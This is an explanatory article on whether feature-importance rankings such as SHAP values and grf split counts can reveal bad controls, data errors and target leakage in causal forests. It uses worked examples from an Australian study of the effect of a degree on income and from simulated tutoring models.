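# Using feature-attribution rankings to find bad controls, data errors and modelling mistakes

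## What the check is and the ideas it needs

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input variable contributed to a model's output. An importance ranking sorts a model's variables by the size of their influence over a whole dataset. Analysts use it to learn what the model relies on and to find mistakes in it. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which hospital patients would die during their stay. The models reached an AUC of about 0.97. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the most influential inputs were the billing codes for palliative care and for a do-not-resuscitate order. Hospitals finalize these codes only after discharge, so they would not be available for a prediction made during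 the stay.

Anyone who knows how hospitals assign these codes can spot the fault from the top few lines of the ranking. A variable that ranks unexpectedly low can also raise suspicion. If age came near the bottom in a model of hospital deaths, an analyst would want to check the age column before trusting the result, since a faulty merge or a block of missing values can strip a variable of its information. The ranking gives only an order, so readers have to use their knowledge of the subject to judge whether a variable is out of place. That judgement also depends on whether the model is meant to predict an outcome or to estimate the effect of an intervention.

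### Predicting an outcome and estimating an effect

A predictive model estimates an outcome from whatever information is available, and its inputs don't have to cause the outcome. Counting umbrellas at eight in the morning is a decent way to predict rain by nine, even though umbrellas have no influence on the weather. Using the palliative-care code is a fault, called target leakage, because the code carries information about the outcome that would not be available when a doctor needs the prediction.

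A causal model estimates a treatment effect, the difference that an intervention makes to an outcome. A treatment can be a drug, a job programme or a university degree. For a headache pill, the effect is how long the headache lasts with the pill minus how long the same headache would last without it. Nobody can both take the pill and not take it, so one of the two lengths is always missing. This is why no real dataset has a column of true treatment effects.

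Errors are harder to find in a causal model than in a predictive one. An analyst can test a predictive model on cases held back from training and count how often it is right, though this test can mislead. Ramadan and colleagues measured their 0.97 on held-back patients whose records contained the same late codes. An analyst cannot compare a causal model's estimates directly with the truth, and so relies on theory, indirect tests and inspection of the model itself.

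Patrick Rehill and Nicholas Biddle, policy researchers at the Australian National University, also point out in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods* (2023) that predictive systems often make decisions directly, whereas causal models mostly inform a person who then decides, so their power is indirect. A wrong variable in a causal model does harm by misleading an official about what a policy achieves.

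### Controls that help and controls that harm

Outside experiments, people who receive a treatment usually differ in other ways from people who do not. A control variable is one the analyst includes to compare people who are similar in that respect. For example, someone asking whether a running club makes people faster would control for age by comparing members with non-members of the same age.

Analysts usually add a control to adjust for a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of targeted cancer drugs, which doctors prescribe more readily to patients with advanced disease, who are also more likely to die. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a drug raises survival from 80 to 90 per cent among 100 early-stage patients and from 30 to 40 per cent among 100 late-stage patients, and that doctors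 give it to 20 of the early group and 80 of the late group. Then 50 of the 100 treated patients survive, against 70 of the 100 untreated. An analyst who doesn't control for stage would see the drug appear to lower survival by 20 percentage points, even though it raises survival by 10 points at each stage.

A mediator is a variable through which the treatment acts on the outcome. If an exercise class lowers blood pressure partly by helping people lose weight, body weight is a mediator. An analyst who compares only people of equal weight removes that part of the benefit and underestimates the total effect. Sometimes the analyst wants to know only the part of the effect that does not pass through the mediator, but estimating that separate effect requires further assumptions.

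A collider is a variable influenced by two others, and controlling for it creates an association between them. Suppose 100 people apply to a college. Half have strong grades and half are good athletes, with 25 people in each of the four combinations, so the two strengths are unrelated. The college admits everyone who has at least one of them, which makes admission a collider. Half of the 50 admitted athletes have strong grades, compared with all of the 25 admitted non-athletes. An observer who looked only at admitted students would wrongly conclude that sport is bad for grades.

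The same thing happens in published research. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) discusses a puzzle about smoking in pregnancy. Infants of smokers had higher mortality overall, but among infants of low birth weight, those of smokers had lower mortality. Birth weight is plausibly a collider, because smoking lowers it and so do unobserved problems such as birth defects and malnutrition. A very light infant whose mother did not smoke must be light for some other reason, which may be more dangerous than smoking. Comparing infants of the same low weight therefore makes smoking look protective.

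A bad control is a variable whose inclusion as a control creates or enlarges bias in the estimated effect. As a rule of thumb, many researchers refuse to control for anything the treatment could have changed. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjustment for such post-treatment variables "almost always a bad idea". The rule is a good default, but Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for some post-treatment variables does no harm, and that controlling for some variables fixed before the treatment does. For example, a study might ask whether one person's civic engagement spreads to a friend. The friendship may come before the engagement, but it depends on the character of both people, so an analyst who looks only at friends has conditioned on a collider.

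Dropping every suspected bad control is not always safe either. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, study designs that compare changes over time in treated and untreated groups. In some of these designs, the comparison is fair only between people who match on a variable that the treatment also affects. Leaving that variable out is then often ill-advised. One of their remedies, valid under stated conditions, is to control for the variable's value before the treatment.

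No statistical routine can determine which case an analyst is in. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) states that the data cannot directly show whether every included variable is a good control, so researchers have to argue the point from theory and knowledge of the field. An importance ranking does not remove that need, but it might show them which variables to argue about first.

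### The causal forest

Rehill and Biddle's claims about rankings concern the causal forest, a method that estimates how a treatment effect varies between people. It adapts the random forest, which makes predictions by combining many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits. Rehill (2024), in *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?*, describes three models used in sequence.

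Two of the models are called nuisance models because the analyst needs their predictions but isn't interested in them for their own sake. One predicts the treatment from the controls, and the other predicts the outcome from the same controls. The method then subtracts each prediction from the actual value. Suppose a woman's background gives her a 70 per cent chance of holding a degree and a predicted income of $80,000. If she has a degree and earns $90,000, she enters the next stage with a treatment value of 0.3 and an outcome value of $10,000. These values are the part of her education and income that the controls do not account for. If the controls include all the confounders and the nuisance models fit well, the subtraction removes selection, which is the tendency of certain kinds of people to end up treated.

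The third is the heterogeneity model, a forest whose trees are split to separate people with large effects from people with small ones. Each tree typically uses half its data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate effects, which guards against overfitting. To estimate the effect for a particular person, the method weights other people by how often they land in the same final group as that person, then computes the effect using those weights. The medical motive for this work is that it may help doctors identify the patients most likely to benefit from a treatment (Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist, 2026, *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*).

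An importance ranking for a causal forest normally describes the heterogeneity model. Controls, good or bad, also affect the estimates through the nuisance models, which the ranking does not cover.

Controls matter more in some studies than in others. Of the 133 applied papers that Rehill reviewed, 54 used experiments, where chance decides who gets the treatment, and 72 relied on observed control variables, where a poor choice of controls can invalidate the whole result. In *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) found in simulations that a few bad controls were enough to bias a related method that also uses machine learning to handle the controls. They concluded that each candidate control needs its own argument from subject knowledge. That is difficult when there are many candidates, so a quick way to find the dangerous ones would be valuable.

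### What Rehill and Biddle claimed

Rehill and Biddle (2023) proposed this check, with SHAP values in mind, in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, which the journal *Data & Policy* published in 2024. SHAP values are feature attributions based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A case's SHAP values sum to its prediction minus the average prediction. In a causal forest the prediction is an estimated effect, so if a degree raises income by $20,000 on average and by an estimated $26,000 for one woman, her SHAP values must add up to $6,000. Her date of birth might contribute $5,000, her father's occupation $2,500 and her sex minus $1,500. These values give a local explanation, meaning an explanation of one prediction. Averaging the absolute size of each feature's contributions over everyone gives a global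 explanation and ranks the features by importance.

They first claim that bad controls which bias the estimates would show up among the most influential variables, where an analyst could notice them. They add that if a variable that ought to have a large effect is missing from the top of the ranking, the data may contain errors. Finally, they claim that someone affected by a policy could check whether the SHAP values for their own case match their priors, meaning that person's beliefs about each variable's effect before seeing the explanation.

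Rehill and Biddle cover all of this in a single paragraph and tested none of it. Elsewhere in the published article, when discussing a simpler importance measure, they give a reason for the claim about bad controls. A forest has to split on a variable before that variable can cause substantial bias, so the variable should appear in a count of splits. The paragraph is a concession in a rather sceptical assessment of SHAP. They thought SHAP output could overwhelm a reader with detail, and they were unsure whether SHAP values are valid for causal forests at all.

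Rehill and Biddle also left open what to do when an explanation and a prior disagree. They called the choice between revising the model and revising the prior "a tricky question" and put it outside the scope of their paper. For example, a man who is sure that his father's trade shaped his career may find that it contributed almost nothing to his estimated effect. Either the model has missed something or he is wrong about his own life, and the SHAP value is the same in both cases.

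### The Australian case

The published article works through one example, the effect of a bachelor's degree on income in Australia. The data come from the 2021–22 wave of the Household Income and Labour Dynamics in Australia (HILDA) survey, with each person's income averaged over three yearly waves. Rehill and Biddle compared people who had a bachelor's degree with people who had only finished high school, 7,874 in all, and fitted a causal forest of 50,000 trees. The estimated average effect was $20,455 with a standard error of $2,001, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly $16,500 to $24,400. That interval reflects only sampling error, so the true effect could lie well outside it if the model includes a bad control or omits a confounder.

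Rehill and Biddle kept 33 of the 6,993 candidate variables in the HILDA survey. They kept so few because HILDA measures most people's income years after they left education, and by then a degree may have influenced almost everything else the survey records about them. For example, graduates earn more partly because they get different jobs, so comparing graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation would remove much of the effect being studied. The variables they kept are mostly facts settled before anyone enrols, such as sex, date of birth, country of birth and the parents' occupations.

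Rehill and Biddle screened out the likely bad controls by reasoning about dates, before they had any ranking. This was sensible, but it means that the case cannot show whether a bad control would have ranked at the top. The screening also limited which controls they could use. In the 2023 preprint, which used an earlier design, they acknowledged that important confounders were probably missing, because a survey taken in adulthood records little about a person's youth beyond family background. They did not consider the design ideal for the question, but chose it partly because so many causal-forest studies rely on observed controls.

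Rehill and Biddle reluctantly excluded the number of children a person has. This is a post-treatment variable and would be a bad control in the nuisance models. It could be useful in the heterogeneity model, since women who have children after their education tend to earn less than similar women who do not, and so gain less from a degree. The R package grf, the usual software for causal forests, accepts different variables for the different models. But Rehill and Biddle needed the Python package EconML for the SHAP values, and according to them it does not allow this, so they left the variable out.

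## How the ranking is computed

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a game's joint payoff fairly among its players. Each player's share is the change in the payoff when that player joins the game, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time. For a model, the players are the input variables, and the payoff is the prediction for one case minus a reference prediction, such as the average.

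### The Shapley formula

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the share of variable i as:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of variables, and S is a group of variables that does not include i. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the variables in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in output when i joins them. The first bracket is a weight. It equals the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. (An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

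Take the model f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ and a case where both variables equal 1. Let the baseline be 0 for both, so that a variable that has not joined counts as 0. The model then has four possible outputs:

- With neither variable, f(0,0) = 0.
- With x₁ alone, f(1,0) = 2.
- With x₂ alone, f(0,1) = 0.
- With both, f(1,1) = 3.

If x₁ joins first, it adds 2, and x₂ then adds 1. If x₂ joins first, it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 3. The two possible orders each have a weight of one half, so the attribution of x₁ is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and that of x₂ is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. They sum to 3, which is the prediction minus the baseline prediction. The term 2x₁ goes entirely to x₁. The term x₁x₂ adds 1 only when both variables are present, so each gets half of it.

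Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole payoff. Interchangeable players must get the same share, and a player who never changes the payoff must get nothing. If two games are added, each player's share must be the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. Shapley's proof assumes that v is given, but someone has to choose v when applying the rule to a model.

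### Leaving a variable out

A trained model needs a value for every input, so the software must fill in a value for any variable treated as unknown. It can use a fixed baseline, as in the example above, or try many values from the dataset and average the resulting predictions. Suppose a person's age is known to be 70 and their employment status is treated as unknown. The software could draw employment statuses from everyone in the data or only from other 70-year-olds. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two averages generally agree only when the inputs are independent, and the choice between them can change the attributions.

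For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula reduces to something much simpler. The prediction is a constant plus a coefficient times each variable. While variable i is unknown, its term contributes the coefficient bᵢ times the average value of xᵢ. Once it is known, the term contributes bᵢ times the actual value. None of the other terms change, so the difference is the same whichever variables joined earlier, and averaging over the orders leaves it as it was:

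φᵢ = bᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat as $500, plus $20 for each square metre, minus $100 for each kilometre from the city centre. The average flat has 50 square metres and is 5 kilometres from the centre, so the average prediction is $1,000. For a flat of 70 square metres that is 3 kilometres from the centre, the model predicts $1,600. The flat's size contributes 20 × (70 − 50) = $400 and its location contributes −100 × (3 − 5) = $200, which add up to the $600 difference from the average prediction.

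A SHAP value therefore depends on the data as well as on the coefficient. If every flat in the dataset had about 50 square metres, the SHAP values for size would all be close to zero, although an extra square metre would still add $20 to the predicted rent.

### From single cases to a ranking

A ranking needs one number per variable for the whole dataset. The usual choice is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average of a variable's SHAP values after dropping the minus signs. With the signs kept, positive and negative contributions would cancel. In the linear model they would cancel exactly, because distances from an average sum to zero. If being a man adds $1,500 to an estimated effect and being a woman subtracts $1,500, the mean absolute SHAP value of sex is $1,500.

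Sex would get the same score whether the model predicted that women gained more than men or that men gained more than women, as long as the margin was the same. A variable's rank therefore doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the predicted effect. An analyst who expects it to raise the effect has to check the individual SHAP values or a plot of them.

Computing the values can be slow because the exact formula requires the model's output for every possible group of variables, and the number of groups doubles with each variable added. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 variables. The 33 variables in the Australian study form about 8.6 billion groups.

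Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP are two common shortcuts. Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of the groups and estimates the attributions by weighted regression. It works for any model because it uses only the model's outputs. TreeSHAP works only for models built from decision trees, but it uses their structure to compute exact values much faster. The grf package has no TreeSHAP, so the R-bloggers tutorial *Explaining a Causal Forest* (2024) used Kernel SHAP on a grf forest, which took 13 minutes. Rehill and Biddle saved time by computing SHAP values for a forest of 1,000 trees instead of the 50,000 in their main analysis.

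### Three other measures of importance

Analysts can also rank variables without SHAP, and software often offers several methods. For example, *Variable importances*, from Google's guide to decision trees, lists both permutation importance and the number of splits that use each variable. The table compares four measures.

| Measure | What goes in | What the number means | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
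| Mean absolute SHAP value | A trained model and a set of cases | How far the variable moves a prediction on average, in the units of the prediction | Often high: many model evaluations for each case |
| Permutation importance | A trained model, a set of cases and their true outcomes | How much the model's error grows when the variable's values are shuffled | Moderate: new predictions for each variable, but no retraining |
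| Drop-and-retrain importance | The training data and the training procedure | How much explanatory power is lost when the model has to do without the variable | High: a new model for each variable |
| Depth-weighted split count | A trained forest | The variable's share of the splits, with early splits counting for more | Almost none |

To compute permutation importance, the software shuffles one column, so that each case receives another case's value, and measures how much worse the predictions become. This requires true values to compare the predictions with, but a causal forest has no true treatment effects to use. Rehill and Biddle mention that the causal-forest package mcf offers a permutation measure anyway, but they say grf has to rely on cruder methods.

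*Variable importance for causal forests* (Bénard and Josse, 2023) adapts the drop-and-retrain approach to treatment effects. It defines a variable's importance as the proportion of the variance in treatment effects that the remaining variables cannot explain. A score of 0.26 means that the remaining variables can explain at most 74 per cent of the variance.

A variable's score is estimated by training one causal forest with all the variables and another without that variable, then measuring how far their estimates differ. Two forests trained on the same variables also differ slightly, because training involves random choices, so the amount of difference that arises by chance is subtracted.

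Removing a variable from a causal model is risky because the variable may be a confounder. Bénard and Josse therefore keep every variable in the nuisance models and remove it only from the heterogeneity model. This isn't enough if a confounder also changes the size of the effect, so they add a correction. In a simulation designed to make the problem severe, the estimated importance of one variable was 1.57 without the correction and 0.98 with it, and the true value was 1. Rehill and Biddle left the method out of the Australian study because of the computing time, as it would have required at least 33 additional forests.

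### How grf counts splits

The measure that comes with grf is much cruder. Its documentation page, *variable importance*, calls it "a simple weighted sum" of how often the trees split on each variable at each depth. By default, the measure counts only splits in the first four levels of each tree and uses a "decay exponent" of 2.

Another causal-forest package, rcf, uses such an exponent in its *variable importance* code. For each level, the code calculates the proportion of splits that use the variable and divides it by the level number raised to the exponent. With an exponent of 2, the four levels have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, so the first split of each tree has 70 per cent of the total weight. Rehill and Biddle describe the weights as halving at each level, which would give the first split only 53 per cent.

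Suppose a variable accounts for 50 per cent of the splits at the first level of the trees, 20 per cent at the second and 10 per cent at each of the next two. Its score is about 0.40, mostly from the first level.

A variable with no influence can still score well above zero, because some of the trees' splits use irrelevant variables and the scores are shares of a fixed total. The grf documentation includes an example with 250 simulated cases and ten variables, only one of which affects the outcome. That variable scores 0.31, and the five irrelevant variables whose scores are shown get between 0.07 and 0.10 each. An equal share among ten variables would be 0.10.

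The order can be wrong too. Bénard and Josse simulated 3,000 cases with eight variables, two of which changed the treatment effect. The split count ranked one of the two first, with a score of 0.49, and the other fifth, at 0.10, behind three variables that had no influence on the effect. Two of these three influenced the outcome in a complicated way that the nuisance model only partly removed. The third was strongly correlated with the top variable, so the trees often split on it instead. Drop-and-retrain importance ranked the two relevant variables at the top, with scores of 0.23 and 0.19, and gave no other variable more than 0.04.

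Bénard and Josse designed this test and used it to judge each method by the quantity that their own method is meant to estimate. They didn't include SHAP. The result is still a problem for anyone who uses split counts to look for suspicious variables. An analyst working down the split-count ranking would have investigated three irrelevant variables before reaching the second of the two that mattered.

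### Why split counts favour variables with many cut points

A tree can split people by date of birth at thousands of different points, but by a yes-or-no answer in only one way. This raises the split count of date of birth for reasons unrelated to its real influence.

One reason is that a variable with more possible splits has more chances to produce a large difference by accident. When it grows a tree, grf chooses the split that makes the estimated treatment effects in the two resulting groups differ most. Suppose a split on an irrelevant variable has a 5 per cent chance of producing a large difference by luck. A yes-or-no variable has only one possible split, so its chance stays at 5 per cent, while a variable with 20 independent cut points has a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them produces a large difference. Real cut points are not independent, because moving a cutoff date by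 a week leaves nearly everyone in the same group, so the actual advantage is smaller.

The other reason is that a tree can use the same variable repeatedly. Once it has separated men from women, it cannot split either group by sex again, but it can divide people by date of birth at every level. With weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, a yes-or-no variable could score at most 0.70, by making the first split in every tree, while a variable with many cut points could reach 1.

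### The ranking in the Australian case

The table below shows split counts for the forest in Rehill and Biddle's published article on the effect of a bachelor's degree. It includes the top ten of the 33 variables and five from further down the ranking.

| Rank | Variable | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date of birth | 0.234 |
| 2 | Father's occupation, status score | 0.131 |
| 3 | Mother's occupation, four-digit code | 0.080 |
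| 4 | Mother's occupation, international code | 0.076 |
| 5 | Mother's occupation, status score | 0.049 |
| 6 | Number of siblings | 0.045 |
| 7 | Country of birth | 0.042 |
| 8 | Country of last school year | 0.039 |
| 9 | Father's occupation, four-digit code | 0.030 |
| 10 | Mother's occupation, two-digit code | 0.029 |
| 19 | Sex | 0.015 |
| 20 | Father's occupation, two-digit code | 0.007 |
| 22 | Mother's occupation, one-digit code | 0.005 |
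| 31 | Father's occupation, one-digit code | 0.001 |
| 33 | Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander origin | 0.000 |

Date of birth accounts for 23 per cent of the weighted splits. Twelve columns describe a parent's occupation in various codings and together account for 46 per cent, so a reader who looks only at individual columns would underestimate how much the forest uses parental occupation.

The occupation codes also fit the pattern that cut-point bias would produce. A one-digit code distinguishes at most ten occupational groups, while a four-digit code can distinguish hundreds. The mother's occupation scores 0.080 with four digits, 0.029 with two and 0.005 with one, and the father's scores fall in the same way. The same parent's occupation ranks 3rd or 22nd depending on how finely the survey recorded it. Bias can't explain the whole difference, because a more detailed code also contains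 more information.

Sex is harder to interpret. It has only two values here and ranks 19th, yet Rehill and Biddle's SHAP plot suggests that men gain more from a degree than women do. The low rank could reflect cut-point bias or a small difference between the sexes. The SHAP values also came from a different forest, built with the EconML package, so the software may explain some of the discrepancy.

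The table in the 2023 preprint is different because the preprint covers the effect of one additional year of education and uses a larger sample of 15,360 people. Date of birth took 52 per cent of the weighted splits and sex came second with 8 per cent, so a variable with only two values can still rank high. Rehill and Biddle also fitted a simple linear summary of the effects in the preprint. It suggested that a year of education raised women's income by about $2,950 less than men's, a large gap given the average effect of $5,753.

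A comparison of the two versions also shows that a ranking omits the direction of a relationship. The status of the father's occupation ranks fourth in the preprint and second in the published article. In the preprint, people whose parents had high-status jobs tended to gain more from education, whereas in the published article, people whose fathers had high-status jobs tended to gain less from a degree. The treatments and samples differ, so both findings could be correct. However, an analyst who believed that a degree matters most for people from poorer families would find the published result reassuring and the preprint's surprising, and could not tell from the rankings which version had found which result.

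### Whether SHAP suits a causal forest

Rehill and Biddle report that the maintainers of grf have questioned whether SHAP values are appropriate for causal forests because of how these forests arrive at an estimate. An ordinary random forest averages its trees' predictions, whereas a causal forest uses its trees only to weight the observations and then calculates a single effect. According to Bénard and Josse, this calculation subtracts the nuisance models' predictions from the treatment and the outcome, then divides the weighted covariance of the two residuals by the weighted variance of the treatment residual.

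Averaging the trees' separate estimates can give a different answer from combining their covariances and variances first, as a causal forest does. Suppose a forest has two trees, and the treatment and outcome values left after the subtraction average zero in each group. One tree places a woman in a group where the covariance of these values is 2 and the variance of the treatment values is 1, which implies an effect of 2. The other places her in a group where the covariance is 1 and the variance is 0.25, which implies an effect of 4. The average of the two effects is 3, but a causal forest that gives the groups equal weight divides the combined covariance of 3 by the combined variance of 1.25 and gets 2.4. A SHAP method that explained each tree separately and averaged the results would therefore explain an estimate of 3 instead of the forest's 2.4.

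Kernel SHAP avoids this problem because it uses only the forest's final estimates. Its exact values would add up to the difference between 2.4 and the average estimate. Rehill and Biddle think the concern extends to any explanation method that ignores how the forest produces its estimates. In the preprint, they are also sceptical because variables play different roles in the nuisance models and the heterogeneity model.

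The objection therefore applies most strongly to shortcuts that treat a causal forest as an average of trees. Kernel SHAP's arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear what we can learn about a causal effect from its values. CausalML's documentation, *Causal Trees/Forests Interpretation with Feature Importance and SHAP Values*, describes the package's SHAP support as experimental.

### Three models, three rankings

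Whichever importance measure is used, each of the three models in a causal forest has its own ranking. The treatment model's ranking lists the variables that best predict who gets a degree, and the outcome model's lists those that best predict income. The heterogeneity model's ranking, which researchers usually publish, concerns only differences in the size of the degree's effect on income. A mother's education might be the best predictor of who goes to university but not affect how much a degree pays.

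In another simulation by Bénard and Josse, one variable was a confounder that influenced both the treatment and the outcome but did not change the size of the effect. It scored 0.03 on the grf split count, the same as variables that played no role. The low score was right for the heterogeneity model, where the variable's true importance was zero, but leaving the variable out of the nuisance models would have biased the estimates.

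A variable can also rank high in one model because of a weakness in another. In the same simulation, two variables influenced only the outcome, but the outcome model again failed to remove their influence completely. As a result, they scored 0.24 and 0.23 in the heterogeneity model, not far below the 0.36 of the only variable that changed the effect.

Analysts can rank the variables in the nuisance models with ordinary methods, such as permutation importance, because the data contain everyone's actual treatment and outcome. A single ranking for the whole sequence of models is harder to obtain. Rehill and Biddle note that some general-purpose methods could trace a variable's influence from the raw data to the final estimate. These methods could not separate the variable's role in removing selection from its role in describing how the effect varies.

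## Whether a bad control rises to the top

Rehill and Biddle predicted that bad controls that cause bias would appear near the top of the ranking. Researchers can't test this with ordinary survey data, because they don't know how much bias each control causes. In an invented example, they write the equations and choose the true effect, so they can calculate the bias exactly.

*Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments* (2025) cites a finding that up to two-thirds of empirical political science studies that make causal claims mistakenly include bad controls.

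The examples below concern tutoring and exam marks. D is the amount of tutoring a pupil receives and Y is the pupil's mark, both measured from their averages. One unit of tutoring raises the mark by one unit, so the true effect is 1. The variables e, e′ and n are random noise, and U is an unobserved cause. All four are independent of each other and have a variance of 1.

The analyst estimates the effect by linear regression and scores each variable by the absolute value of its coefficient times its standard deviation. This gives almost the same ranking as SHAP. If the variables are normally distributed and the software fills in unknown values from the whole dataset, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.80 times this score.

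### A collider that takes all the importance

Suppose the analyst controls for the teacher's rating of each pupil's progress, M. The teacher gives credit for attending tutoring and for a good mark, so the rating is a collider:

Y = D + e

M = D + Y + n

The regression correctly gives tutoring a coefficient of 1 when the rating is left out. Adding the rating lowers tutoring's coefficient to 0 and gives the rating a coefficient of 0.5.

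An extra unit of tutoring raises a pupil's rating by 1 directly and by another 1 through the mark. If two pupils have the same rating but one had an extra unit of tutoring, the sum of the noise terms e and n must be 2 lower for that pupil. On average, e accounts for half of this difference, which lowers the mark by 1 and exactly cancels the benefit of the tutoring. Tutoring therefore appears useless among pupils with equal ratings.

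The rating has a standard deviation of 2.45, so it scores 1.22, and tutoring scores 0. Here the bad control ranks first, as Rehill and Biddle predict, and the treatment's score of zero is a second warning.

A mediator that carries the whole effect also ranks first. Suppose tutoring (D) raises marks (Y) only by improving a pupil's knowledge of the syllabus (M), so that M = D + n and Y = M + e, where n and e are noise. Controlling for knowledge moves the estimated effect of tutoring from 1 to 0. Knowledge then has an attribution score of 1.41, and tutoring has a score of 0.

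With the mediator, zero is the correct size of the effect that does not pass through knowledge, but it is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know whether tutoring works. The zero with the teacher's rating is not the size of any real effect. An analyst can't use the ranking to tell the two cases apart and has to know how the teacher arrives at the ratings.

### A bad control at the bottom of the ranking

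Suppose the analyst controls for Z, the time each pupil spent at a chess club. Ambitious parents (U₁) pay for tutoring and send their children to chess. A taste for puzzles (U₂) draws children to chess and raises their marks. Chess itself has no effect on marks.

D = U₁ + e

Y = D + U₂ + e′

Z = U₁ + U₂ + n

Researchers call this structure an M-graph, after the shape of its diagram. Chess is a collider because it depends on both unobserved causes. Among children who play the same amount of chess, those with ambitious parents tend to like puzzles less. They also get more tutoring, so controlling for chess makes tutoring look less useful than it is, lowering its estimated effect from 1 to 0.8.

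A rule that allows only variables fixed before the treatment would not exclude chess, since the children may have joined the club years before they had a tutor. Rehill and Biddle acknowledge this gap in their paper on fairness and mention a continuing debate about how much bias such structures cause in real research.

A larger model might include ten more predictors of the mark, such as sleep or class size, each independent of everything else and with a coefficient and a standard deviation of 1. Tutoring would then rank first of the twelve variables with a score of 1.13, followed by the ten new predictors with 1.00 each. Chess would rank last with 0.69.

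The only variable that biases the estimate therefore ranks last. An analyst who checked the variables in order would investigate ten harmless ones first. Removing any of those ten would leave the estimate at 0.8, apart from sampling error.

Chess is much easier to spot in the nuisance models. The nuisance model for the outcome leaves out tutoring, so chess also predicts the mark through its association with tutoring. Its coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.67 and its score rises to 1.15, which ranks it first among the eleven variables. In the nuisance model for the treatment, chess scores 0.58 and the other ten variables score zero, because only chess is related to tutoring.

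### A control that enlarges an existing bias

A control that is neither a collider nor a mediator can also do harm. Let Z now be how close a pupil lives to the tutoring centre. Living closer leads to more tutoring but affects marks in no other way. Diligence (U) is unmeasured and leads to both more tutoring and better marks, so it is an omitted confounder.

D = 2Z + 0.5U + e

Y = D + 0.5U + e′

Without controlling for closeness, the estimate is 1.05, with a bias of 0.05 that comes from diligence. Controlling for closeness raises the estimate to 1.20 and makes the bias about four times as large.

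Diligence adds 0.25 to the covariance between tutoring and marks, and the regression divides that covariance by the variance of tutoring. The full variance of tutoring is 5.25, so diligence biases the tutoring coefficient by 0.25/5.25, or about 0.05. Most of that variance comes from closeness, so controlling for closeness leaves only 1.25 and raises the bias to 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. The confounding is the same, but the analyst has removed most of the variation in tutoring that had nothing to do with diligence.

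*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) describes the same mechanism in a theory that also covers models fitted by machine learning. When the observed controls explain more of the treatment, less variation remains for estimating the effect, so omitted variables can cause more bias.

In the outcome model that contains tutoring, closeness scores only 0.40, against 2.75 for tutoring. With the ten extra predictors included, closeness would again rank last of twelve. Its coefficient is −0.4, as if living near the centre lowered a pupil's marks. The coefficient is negative because, among pupils with equal tutoring, those who live close tend to be less diligent. The minus sign might make an analyst wonder, but an importance ranking doesn't show it.

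Controls extracted from images can cause a more extreme problem. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (2026) considers how a visual feature of an advertisement affects consumer engagement. An analyst might control for the rest of the picture with a numerical summary of the image, but standard summaries also encode the feature under study. The control then contains part of the treatment, much as target leakage puts part of the answer among a predictive model's inputs. Such a control would probably dominate the treatment model's feature ranking, because it comes close to recording the treatment.

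### How far a control moves the estimate

The chess and tutoring-centre examples suggest that bias depends on a control's links with both the outcome and the treatment. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, give the exact relationship for linear regression. When an analyst adds a control Z, the estimated effect shifts by:

√[ R²(Y~Z|D) × R²(D~Z) / (1 − R²(D~Z)) ] × SD(Y given D) / SD(D)

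R²(Y~Z|D) is the proportion of the outcome's remaining variance that Z explains, after the treatment has explained what it can. R²(D~Z) is the proportion of the treatment's variance that Z explains. SD(Y given D) is the standard deviation of the outcome's residual, the part that the treatment does not explain. If the regression has other controls, the analyst first removes whatever they explain from every term.

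Cinelli and Hazlett developed the formula to study unmeasured confounders. But they point out that its arithmetic holds whether or not the regression has a causal meaning, so the formula also works for bad controls.

In the chess club example, the mark's residual given tutoring has a variance of 2, and chess explains 0.4 of that 2, so R²(Y~Z|D) is 0.2. Chess explains one-sixth of the variance in tutoring, and one-sixth divided by five-sixths is also 0.2. The square root of their product is 0.2. Both standard deviations equal √2, so their ratio is 1. The shift is therefore 0.2, which matches the fall from 1 to 0.8.

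The table applies the formula to three of the controls. The outcome part is R²(Y~Z|D), and the treatment part is R²(D~Z) divided by 1 − R²(D~Z).

| Control | Outcome part | Treatment part | Ratio of standard deviations | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's rating | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chess club | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Closeness to the centre | 0.03 | 3.20 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

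Closeness explains only 3 per cent of the remaining variation in marks, but it changes the estimate nearly as much as chess does because it explains 76 per cent of the variation in tutoring.

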